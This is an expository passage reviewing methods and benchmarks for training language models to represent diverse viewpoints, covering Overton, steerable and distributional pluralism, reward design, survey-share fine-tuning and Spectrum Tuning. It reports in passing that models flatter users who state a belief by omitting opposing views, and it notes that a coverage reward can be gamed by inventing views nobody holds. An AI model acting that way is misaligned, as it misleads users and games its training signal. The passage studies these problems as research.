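The writing instructions worsen the problem by requiring every response to take a side and argue for it strongly. A respondent's mild agreement that men should have priority for jobs may therefore lead to much the same advice as strong agreement. An assistant could explain that many people hold this view, and why others reject it, without recommending it. *PLURAL*'s pairs do not teach this, because each response argues for only one side.

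## Training on answers that set out several viewpoints

Developers can instead train a model on examples written with several viewpoints in mind. The table illustrates three kinds with invented answers about whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Kind of example | Invented answer | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Several positions in one answer | "Supporters point to cleaner air. Others would exempt disabled drivers and deliveries. Some shopkeepers want no change, because their customers come by car." | Including the positions that people hold |
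| Agreement-seeking statement | "The city should try a small expansion for six months, exempt disabled drivers and deliveries, and publish the effect on shops." | Approval from people on every side |
| Matched answers | When asked for the case in favour: "Fewer cars mean cleaner air and safer crossings." When asked for the case against: "Shops lose customers who can't walk far." | Equal quality for both requests |

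Answers with several positions teach Overton pluralism. Matched answers teach a form of steerable pluralism, because the model has to argue well for whichever side the user names. An agreement-seeking statement takes a single position, possibly nobody's first choice, so it doesn't directly teach any of the three forms of pluralism. These examples don't show a model how common each view is unless the answers mention it, so they do little to teach distributional pluralism.

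### From several models to one

Ordinary alignment already moves models some way towards Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that aligned models write longer answers than pretrained ones, and that one such answer tends to cover the content of several answers from the pretrained model. Training that makes a model's answers more alike can therefore make each answer broader. But the views in these broader answers are the ones the pretrained model tends to produce, which may not be the ones people hold.

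Modular Pluralism, a system that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues presented in 2024, combines models to try to widen the range of viewpoints in an answer. The researchers fine-tuned several small models, each on texts from a different community. For an Overton answer, each community model comments on the question and a larger model summarises the comments. The same community models can serve the other two forms of pluralism.

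The system has to run several models for every answer, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting of the modules can recover a perspective that all of them lack. Its evaluation was also indirect. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that it consisted of checking answers for values from an existing list and asking judges which of two answers was more pluralistic. Neither test measures how much of the public's range of views an answer covers.

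### Rewarding a model for coverage

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, one of the few studies of Overton pluralism, trains a single small model to present several perspectives without being asked. Its method, OP-GRPO, uses supervised fine-tuning followed by group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

The viewpoints come from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with relevant values, rights and duties that a GPT model wrote and human annotators then reviewed. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. For SFT, another model turned the perspectives into 16,000 example answers, each with a list of perspectives and a readable summary. GRPO then used 12,000 situations.

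The GRPO reward gives up to 1.5 points for covering the reference perspectives, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. To measure coverage, a sentence-similarity model compares each perspective in the answer with each reference. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough. Each can be matched only once, so the model being trained can't earn extra credit by rephrasing the same reference.

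The matching rule strongly affects the score. On situations with five reference perspectives, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 with the full method, 39.4 without one-to-one matching, and 42.0 with an off-the-shelf similarity model instead of one tuned for the task.

The test set contained another 2,000 ValuePrism situations. The scores below are the average probability (in percent), as estimated by an entailment model, that an answer expresses a reference perspective.

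| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for several perspectives | After OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | | 34.0 | |
| GPT-5.4 | | 39.2 | |

Modular Pluralism also scored 39.2. The trained models did better than much larger ones, but their training included thousands of perspectives from the same dataset, while GPT-5.4's did not. The main results omit a model trained only with SFT, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning added beyond training on the example answers.

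### Longer answers and views that nobody holds

When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding repetition, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, whereas with the reward their length levelled off. Coverage barely changed (53.9 without the reward and 54.6 with it). The untrained models wrote longer answers than the trained ones, so length does not explain the trained models' advantage. Giving the two rewards equal weight lowered coverage to 43.7.

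The reward does not penalize unsupported views. If a situation has five reference perspectives, an answer that matches three of them and adds four distinct views that nobody holds earns as much as an answer with just the three. An extra view might match a reference, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. A developer could fix this by also rewarding validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people support.

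The references are weak evidence of what people believe. A model wrote them, and some exist only because the researchers wanted at least five per situation. Annotators can agree that a perspective is relevant without knowing anyone who holds it.

Using a language model as the judge might not solve these problems. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that leading models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contains. A judge with that weakness could reward a model for restating one opinion in different words.

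### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, the 60-question benchmark described earlier, from the views of 1,208 people in the US. The sample matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of the questions concern political disputes such as gun control, and the rest cover subjects such as work, religion and family.

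Each participant answered three questions. For each, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint.

People approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the groups hold different views. But the algorithm formed the groups from these same votes, so some difference was bound to appear.

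An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score rises to only 0.69.

Very small groups help explain these low scores. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found almost eight viewpoints per question on average, with 19 on one. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but those four belonged to only 6.8% of participants, or about one person per viewpoint. Each of these viewpoints counts as much toward the score as the largest group's. But one participant's votes don't show that a view has either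 the evidence or the public support that Sorensen and colleagues require of a reasonable answer.

The models average 0.48 on a second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by the size of its group. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better, at 0.53. So the models often fail to represent even the most common view. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered no viewpoint. The scores may be low partly because people with the same opinion disagree about whether an answer expresses it.

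### How far to trust the automated score

Collecting new ratings for every model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested an automated judge on the 15 political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a participant's written view and ratings of other models' answers, then predicted how the participant would rate a new answer. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings.

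They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven scores in each ranking still came from people. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge overrated, raises the correlation to about 0.68. The models' scores are close together, so small errors easily change their order. The judge may still detect large improvements, but it is a poor basis for choosing between similar models.

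Newer models were not consistently better by this measure. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for the older o4-mini.

Fu and colleagues tested whether OP-GRPO works beyond ValuePrism, using an adjusted version of OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Training raised every model's score, with Qwen3-8B rising from 0.337 to 0.428. But the gains over prompting were only 8% to 27%, compared with 72% to 115% on ValuePrism. The trained Qwen2.5-3B beat GPT-OSS-20B by 37% on ValuePrism but scored lower on OvertonBench (0.359 against 0.421), where GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.441. Much of the advantage on ValuePrism therefore probably came from learning what that dataset's perspectives look like. The gain on OvertonBench is promising but needs confirmation from human ratings.

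### Viewpoints from online discussions

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) introduced PLURALEVAL in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. It takes its viewpoints from about 1,200 existing Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. A pipeline splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group. A language model then checks which summaries an answer expresses.

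Human raters preferred the groups to those of another language-model method 65.5% of the time. The matching model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs of answers and opinions, where guessing would give about 50%. In most of its errors, it accepted an opinion that made a subtly different point on the same topic. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all the evaluated models equally, so comparisons between them remain valid. That may not hold if some models write vaguer answers, since a vague sentence can seem to match several opinions.

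The researchers did not test whether people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic, because a judge would need to know every opinion in the thread. A reviewer pointed out that one experiment counted the viewpoints covered across several generated answers, whereas a user normally sees only one answer. A model could score well by giving a different one-sided answer each time, which is not Overton pluralism.

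The main finding is that models flatter users who reveal a belief, covering fewer of the opposing views. They also judge public opinion less accurately. In one test, GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying which of two opinions had received more votes fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief. Training examples should therefore include users who state an opinion and still receive an answer with several views, because a model that has only seen neutral questions may not learn to give such answers.

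### Statements written to win agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning Language Models to Find Agreement among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a small group would endorse. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, then rated candidate statements. A reward model learned to predict a person's rating from that person's written opinion. The system combined the predicted ratings for everyone in the group and chose the statement with the best combined score.

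How the system combines the predictions determines how much protection a minority gets. Suppose five residents rate two statements about car-free streets from 1 to 7. Four give the first statement a 7 and one gives it a 1, while all five give the second a 5. The first has the higher average (5.8 against 5), but the second wins if statements are ranked by the rating of their least satisfied resident.

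Participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of a prompted model more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinions written by people more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. The statements therefore depended on the opinions the model was given, and were not so bland that anyone would accept them.

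The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, adds a round of criticism in which group members comment on the chosen statement and the system uses their comments to revise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. An analysis of the wording found that successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position.

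Minority views therefore influenced the text, but a reader could not necessarily recover them from it. A statement that all five members support can look just like one that four support and one rejects. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that broad agreement preserves the underlying disagreement. Publishing the objections next to the statement, much as Xu and colleagues suggest for single decisions, would keep that disagreement visible. The objections would also be useful training data for Overton pluralism, since each comes from someone who holds the view it expresses.

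### Approval that is high and equal on each side

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes asking people whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, even if it also includes others. By this measure, the best answer has the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

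Stray rejects another definition of neutrality, under which a model should never change anyone's political opinions. A developer could train for that by penalising any shift in how people intend to vote. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and a model trained this way might hide strong arguments or even lie to stop them.

Suppose 90% of non-drivers and 60% of drivers say that one answer about car-free streets fairly includes their view, while 72% of each group say so about another. Stray's rule picks the second. A third answer might have 95% approval among non-drivers and 75% among drivers. Both groups approve of it more than of the second answer, but a strict requirement of equal percentages would exclude it. A developer could instead choose the answer whose lowest approval rate among the groups is highest. That seems close to Stray's intention, since he also describes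 the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once.

The proposal could also serve as a training reward. A reward model would predict each side's approval, and training would raise the lowest predicted approval. OvertonBench already contains suitable human ratings, though Poole-Dayan and colleagues used them only for evaluation. Someone would still have to decide what the sides are. Two sides are a natural choice for an American election, but in a debate over car-free streets they would leave out residents who want car-free streets with exemptions.

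A vague, centrist answer can seem neutral without representing anyone's view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' OvertonScores, which measure how well they represent different viewpoints, with an earlier study in which people judged models' political slant. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between OvertonScore and perceived neutrality, but the comparison covers only seven models, too few to establish a trade-off.

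### Matched answers and political even-handedness

Developers have published more about testing even-handedness than about how much training improves it. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic described using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits, including balance on political subjects. It tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, with a Claude model judging whether the two answers in each pair showed equal quality and engagement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

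OpenAI took a similar approach in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), using about 500 questions worded to reflect different political leanings. One of its five measures of bias is whether an answer covers one side more fully than the other. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Both companies compared finished models that differ in many ways, so their figures can't show how much the training for balance contributed.

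A model can treat both sides equally by helping neither. *VAL-Bench* (2025) compares models' paired answers on real controversies and measures how far the two answers agree. Claude models scored almost three times as high as GPT models, and refusals explain much of the variation. A model that refuses both requests is consistent but represents neither view, while one that argues each side well on request may look inconsistent on such a test. For steerable pluralism, a better reward would be based on the weaker of the two answers, as rated by people who hold the position it presents.

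Existing models may also be unable to write good examples for every position. *POW* (2025), a study of which political views models will express, found that most seemed unable to express authoritarian-left or right-liberal perspectives. If the same models write the matched answers, the training data could lack those positions.

Using models as judges brings a further risk. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models give balanced answers to contested questions and can argue for either side, but take definite stances when they act as judges. A judge that takes a side could favor that side's arguments, and training on its judgments would then pass that preference on to the new model.

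### False balance on factual questions

All these methods could teach a model to treat settled questions as open. Every situation in OP-GRPO's training data has at least five perspectives, so training never rewards the model for explaining that one answer is correct. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism should not be given five positions as if they were equally credible.

Stray's rule has the same problem. An answer can describe a false belief fairly and then explain why it is wrong, but people who hold the belief may approve of the answer less if it includes the correction. Rewarding equal approval would then encourage the model to soften the correction. OvertonBench doesn't test for this problem, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that facts alone cannot settle.

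Always giving a single answer to factual questions would avoid false balance, but it would also present disputed facts as settled. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, where the answer depends on which sources or authorities one recognises. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the dispute, and reasoning mode made the results worse on balance.

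Training data should therefore include both settled and disputed questions. A preference pair could favour a clear answer over a list of positions when the question is settled, and an answer that sets out each party's claims when it concerns a disputed border. The model could then learn when to include several views, which it can't learn from a dataset made up entirely of disagreements. None of the training studies above measured whether its method increased false balance.

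### Multi-view examples or more varied annotators?

None of these studies compares training on multi-view answers with recruiting more varied annotators at equal cost. Fu and colleagues compare OP-GRPO with prompting and with Modular Pluralism, but not with training on ordinary preference data from a diverse group of people. They also reused existing perspectives, so the cost of their method excludes collecting people's views.

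A fair comparison would give two teams the same budget. One would pay people to write and check viewpoints, then combine them into multi-view answers. The other would pay a varied group to compare responses, and would record which choices came from the same person. Each team would train a copy of the same model, and new participants would rate both copies on all three forms of pluralism. The model trained on multi-view answers would probably score higher on Overton pluralism, because its training examples demonstrate the behaviour that the test rewards. It might well score lower on steering, since a short summary of a position gives little information about how someone who holds it would answer a different question.

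## Training on the full spread of human answers

Developers can teach a model how common each view is by training it on many people's separate answers to the same question. Suppose 100 residents each write what the city should do about car-free streets. Fifty ask for a broad expansion, 30 for an expansion with exemptions and 20 for no change. The dataset pairs each of the 100 answers with the question and marks none as preferred or rejected.

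### Why training on samples preserves their proportions

Supervised fine-tuning on these answers uses cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded answer. If p(y) is the share of residents who gave answer y and q(y) is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y).$$

| Model's probabilities for the three answers | Average loss |
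|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 |
| One-third each | 1.10 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 2.31 |
| 70%, 30%, 0% | Infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the residents' shares. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for an answer is q(y) − p(y), the model's probability minus the residents' share. For a model that starts at 98/1/1, the slope for broad expansion is 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48, so training lowers its score. The slope for no change is −0.19, so training raises its score. The slopes are all zero only when every probability matches its share. Unlike the ideal DPO solution, this solution has no β that could turn a 60% majority into a 98% one.

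The calculation treats each position as a single answer. Real residents word the same position in many ways, so a model has to learn the share of residents who hold each position from texts that rarely repeat. It can also memorise individual answers if it sees them too often, so *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains for only one pass through the data.

### What instruction tuning takes away

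Pretraining uses the same loss on a huge corpus, so a pretrained model starts with a broad spread of possible answers. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much of that spread remains after instruction tuning turns the model into an assistant. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a description and some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had it predict the next answer.

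Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what assistants are trained on. On ordinary benchmarks with one correct answer, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The tuned models could still use examples to work out what a task required, but they were worse at using them to override prior expectations about the answer.

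Instruction-tuned models also gave less varied answers. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, the researchers drew 100 responses from each model and counted the distinct valid ones. When the prompt contained a description and three examples, pretrained models produced 44 on average and instruction-tuned models 21. With only the description, pretrained models produced 6 and instruction-tuned models 12, because most of the pretrained models' output did not answer the request.

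These comparisons can't show which part of instruction tuning causes the damage. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) changed one thing at a time. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six value dimensions, they trained one copy of each model towards each end. The models soon chose the trained side by default. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side.

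In most of these failures, the models could also no longer recognize which answer expressed the requested value. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models on questions that asked only which answer matched a described value. Recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the trained default mostly remained. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, examples that only identify the view behind an answer seem useful for steerable pluralism, and they don't require anyone to say which answer is better.

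### Learning from one person's answers in sequence

Spectrum Suite, the dataset behind Spectrum Tuning, combines over 40 sources into more than 90 tasks. Sorensen and colleagues looked for four kinds of data:

- judgements that naturally vary between people, such as opinions, chatbot preferences and ratings of offensive language
- collections of interchangeable texts, such as haiku
- draws from known random distributions, such as coin flips
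- problems that require reasoning under uncertainty

Several of Spectrum Suite's sources are preference datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment. Spectrum Suite puts one person's choices in a sequence and trains the model to predict each choice from the earlier ones. This is possible only because those datasets have an identifier for each annotator. DPO, by contrast, pools everyone's choices into preference pairs.

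For each sequence, the training algorithm works as follows.

1. It takes a description of the task and a set of examples. Each example has an output, such as a survey answer, and may have an input, such as the question.
2. It shuffles the examples, since their order carries no information.
3. It removes the description 20% of the time, so that the model learns to work from examples alone.
4. It writes out the description, if there is one, followed by each input and output, with a marker at the end of every output.
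5. It calculates cross-entropy on the outputs only. If there is no description, it also skips the first output, which the model would have little basis for predicting.
6. It updates the model and moves on, passing through the whole dataset once.

The first output trains the model to predict the overall distribution. Before the model knows anything about a resident, its best prediction about car-free streets is 50% for a broad expansion, 30% for exemptions and 20% for no change. Later outputs train it to adapt its predictions to the resident's earlier answers. Suppose that 20% of residents who want a broad expansion oppose higher parking charges, compared with 50% of those who want exemptions and 80% of those who want no change. Once the model has seen a resident oppose the charges, its best prediction becomes 24/37/39. The same data can therefore train both distributional and steerable pluralism.

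### Results on unseen datasets

Sorensen and colleagues trained all three pretrained models in this way and tested them on datasets from separate sources. The models received only a description and a question. The researchers used JS divergence to compare the models' probabilities for the valid answers with the target distribution. The table averages the published results over the three models.

| Test | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained | Spectrum Tuning |
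|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in different countries | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| British opinions on policy | 0.371 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Book preferences by group | 0.306 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.294 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| Film ratings | 0.114 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Judgements about number patterns | 0.121 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Draws from an urn | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| Average | 0.228 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

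Across seven tests and three models, Spectrum Tuning came closer to the target than the pretrained version in 10 of 21 comparisons, did equally well in 10 and did worse in 1. Its advantage over pretrained models was much smaller than its advantage over instruction-tuned models, which was large on every test. About half of the average improvement over pretrained models came from the urn test, which involves no human opinions, and there was almost no improvement on British policy opinions.

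Spectrum Tuning also made models more likely to give valid answers. The JS divergence scores don't reflect this practical benefit because the researchers first rescaled each model's probabilities so that the valid answers added up to 100%. Before rescaling, pretrained models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning. Given only a description, Spectrum-tuned models also produced 37 distinct valid responses per 100, about three times as many as instruction-tuned models.

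Predictions of individuals improved less. On multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning matched the pretrained model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. For example, Gemma correctly predicted a person's next World Values Survey answer 42.1% of the time before the tuning and 42.6% after it. Sorensen later combined the method with further training on each test dataset in a system called Opt-ICL. It ranked first overall in a competition on modelling disagreement between annotators, both for predicting individual ratings and for predicting their distribution. However, another team predicted individual ratings much more accurately on two of the four datasets.

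### Does the kind of data matter, or just the amount?

Sorensen and colleagues used the same training method on ordinary knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and on a same-sized sample of Spectrum Suite, to separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

| Training data | Sequences | Average JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained models) | 0 | 0.083 |
| Capability benchmarks | 3,900 | 0.111 |
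| Sample of Spectrum Suite | 3,900 | 0.086 |
| All Spectrum Suite training data | 38,800 | 0.069 |

The kind of data matters. With equal numbers of sequences, training on tasks with one right answer moved the models away from the target distributions, while training on the varied data left them about as close to them as before. The varied data improved on the pretrained models only when there was more of it.

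Some of the improvement from 3,900 to 38,800 sequences could come from the additional training updates. With the main settings, each update used 2,048 sequences, so the full dataset allowed only about 19 updates. The experiments with 3,900 sequences had about two, if they used the same settings. The researchers suspected that their models had trained too little, and reducing the number of sequences per update to 256 lowered the average divergence further, to 0.063.

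The experiment also doesn't show that human opinions produced the gain. About 6,600 of the 38,800 sequences contain computer-generated random draws, and another 7,452 contain votes from Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. Sorensen and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which sources matter most. Removing one source at a time would help answer this. If random draws alone produced most of the gain, a developer could get it without recruiting anyone.

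When the researchers trained only on the first output of each sequence, the average divergence was 0.067, no worse than with the full method. When they trained only on the last output, it rose to 0.103. The models evidently learn the distribution by predicting an answer before seeing any others. Training on the whole sequence helped them learn from examples. Given three examples and no description, models trained this way produced 42 distinct valid responses per 100, compared with 33 for models trained only on first outputs.

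### The cost in chat quality

Spectrum Tuning does not produce a good chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2, its models scored close to the pretrained models and far below the assistants.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.8 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.1 | 33.5 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The trained models also follow descriptions regardless of their content, so they lack an assistant's safeguards. Sorensen and colleagues think developers may be able to combine the two kinds of training, but that the goals may also conflict so much that they need separate models.

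When the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level they had reached starting from the pretrained models. The narrowing is therefore reversible, which is encouraging for combining the two kinds of training. They report no chat scores for these versions, so it is unclear how useful the models remain as assistants.

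### Training directly on survey shares

When survey results are available, a developer can use the share of people who chose each answer as the training target. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) presents SubPOP, a dataset built for this purpose. It has 3,362 questions from American surveys and about 70,000 group-question pairs, each with that group's distribution of answers. The training set covers 22 groups, defined by traits such as region, education, religion and political party.

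The model receives a description of a group and a question, and training minimises the KL divergence from the group's real distribution of answers to the model's probabilities. Minimising cross-entropy on individual answers has the same solution. The researchers measured the remaining error with Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. If the model wrongly moves 10% of the probability from "very likely" to "somewhat likely", the error is smaller than if it moves it to "very unlikely".

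Suh and colleagues compared three ways to present the same survey results to Llama 2 7B.

| Training target | Distance on new questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 |
| 50 copies of the question, with answers in proportion | 0.110 |
| 100 copies of the question, with answers in proportion | 0.107 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 |

Keeping only the most common answer lost almost all of the benefit. Repeating each answer in proportion to how often people gave it worked nearly as well as training on the exact shares, as the cross-entropy calculation predicts, but required 50 or 100 times as many training examples.

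Judging by the published averages, training on exact shares reduced the distance on new questions by 32% to 40% across four models compared with the best prompting method, although the paper's text gives a range of 32% to 46%. The improvement was similar on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The best model's distance was still 0.094, about three times the 0.031 expected from sampling error alone.

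Training on SubPOP also helped with groups that were not in its training data. For age groups, the training closed an average of 45% of the gap between the untrained model's error and the sampling error, almost the same as for groups in the data. The gain was smaller for some other groups missing from the data, such as Orthodox Christians (30%).

A general shift towards American opinion could have produced these gains without any steering. To test for this, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's answers for every other group. The trained model, unlike the untrained one, reproduced the human pattern in which people with similar levels of education answer more alike. Agarwal and colleagues reported no such check for *PLURAL*'s country models, which differed little from one another after DPO.

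The task was harder when training started from a chat model. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began at 0.308 because it put nearly all its probability on one option. Training reduced this to 0.109, close to the base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, the chat version remained clearly behind, at 0.148 compared with 0.121. Training on answer shares can remove much of the chat model's error on questions like those in the training data, but the improvement transferred less well to another survey.

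More questions would probably help, though with diminishing returns. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Extending the trend, the researchers estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to bring its distance down to 0.07.

A model can match the share of a group that gives each answer to separate questions and still combine those answers in ways that people in the group don't, as with support for car-free streets and parking charges. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) tests for this by comparing whole patterns of answers as well as shares on each question, including for unfamiliar topics and countries. Training a model to reproduce these patterns requires records of each individual's answers, like those in Spectrum Suite.

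### From multiple choice to open answers

Most people who use an assistant don't ask it multiple-choice questions. A model that splits its probability correctly between answer options might still write the same essay every time someone asks an open question.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the answer shares from American opinion surveys and looked for a change in its open answers. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions afterwards. Part of this drop came from reducing overconfidence, since a single temperature adjustment lowered the distance to 0.17. Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially when the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are.

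Jo then generated 100 free-form responses to each of eight questions and found no discernible difference from the original model's. Only two of the questions, on the death penalty and universal healthcare, were about politics, and Jo read the responses for general trends without measuring the share that took each side. A modest shift could have gone unnoticed. The result is still plausible, because the training changed only the probabilities of single letters.

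But multiple-choice training can affect open answers. After Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value dimension, the models increasingly took that side in their own words, even on topics outside the training data. They also became worse at arguing for the other side on request, though this decline came later than the one in the multiple-choice test. Every training example favoured the same side, so the models could learn a general preference for one value. Survey shares push a model in different directions on different questions, and it can match them by adjusting its letter probabilities without changing what it would write. This explanation is a guess, because the models and tests also differed. If it is right, training on one-sided data affects open answers more readily than training on balanced data.

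Jo tried training on open answers themselves, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people give short answers to prompts such as "name something people read". Total variation distance on new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and in 20% of cases the model still produced no answer that the panel had given. After this training, about a third of the model's short stories also broke off early, and its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline, probably because it had learned to end its answers after a few words.

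Spectrum Suite includes longer texts, which may be why models trained on it avoid such a narrow habit. On free-text tests, these models predicted human answers about as well as pretrained models did, with 28 ties, 4 improvements and 1 decline. But the tests of distributional pluralism all used a fixed list of valid answers, so they don't establish that the models would write essays for and against a policy in the right proportions.

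Part of the difficulty is in sampling answers in the right proportions, rather than in knowing what people think. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to match their sampled answers to a stated distribution. On new prompts about urns and national opinions, the error fell from 0.25 at the best temperature to 0.04 or less, and the training also helped on an unfamiliar task about book preferences. For open questions, varying the wording of the prompt can help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to name an occupation 200 times, as a survey respondent would. The entropy of the answers, which is zero if they are all identical, was 0.73 with one fixed prompt and 1.91 with ten paraphrases. Changing only the spacing and punctuation made little difference. However, more varied answers do not necessarily match the real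 distribution of occupations.

Dierking and colleagues propose controlling the mix of views in open answers directly. A developer chooses a target distribution, which could come from a survey. During reinforcement learning, a language model judges which position each answer takes, and a penalty grows as the mix moves away from the target. If p is the mix that ordinary training would produce and q is the target, the ideal mix is

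$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where s is a position and α rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty becomes stronger. The method changes how often each position appears, but not which answers the reward favours within that position. If ordinary training would back a broad expansion of car-free streets 98% of the time and the target is 50/30/20, the share falls to about 88% at α = 0.5 and 60% at α = 0.9.

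In two preliminary experiments, the method moved free-form answers closer to the target on one value dimension while training also rewarded a position on another. To save computation, it applies the target to all relevant prompts together rather than to each prompt separately. A model could therefore satisfy a 50–50 target by always giving individualist advice about work and collectivist advice about family. Dierking and colleagues consider the overall mix the more natural goal, but someone who asked such a model only about work would never see collectivist advice.
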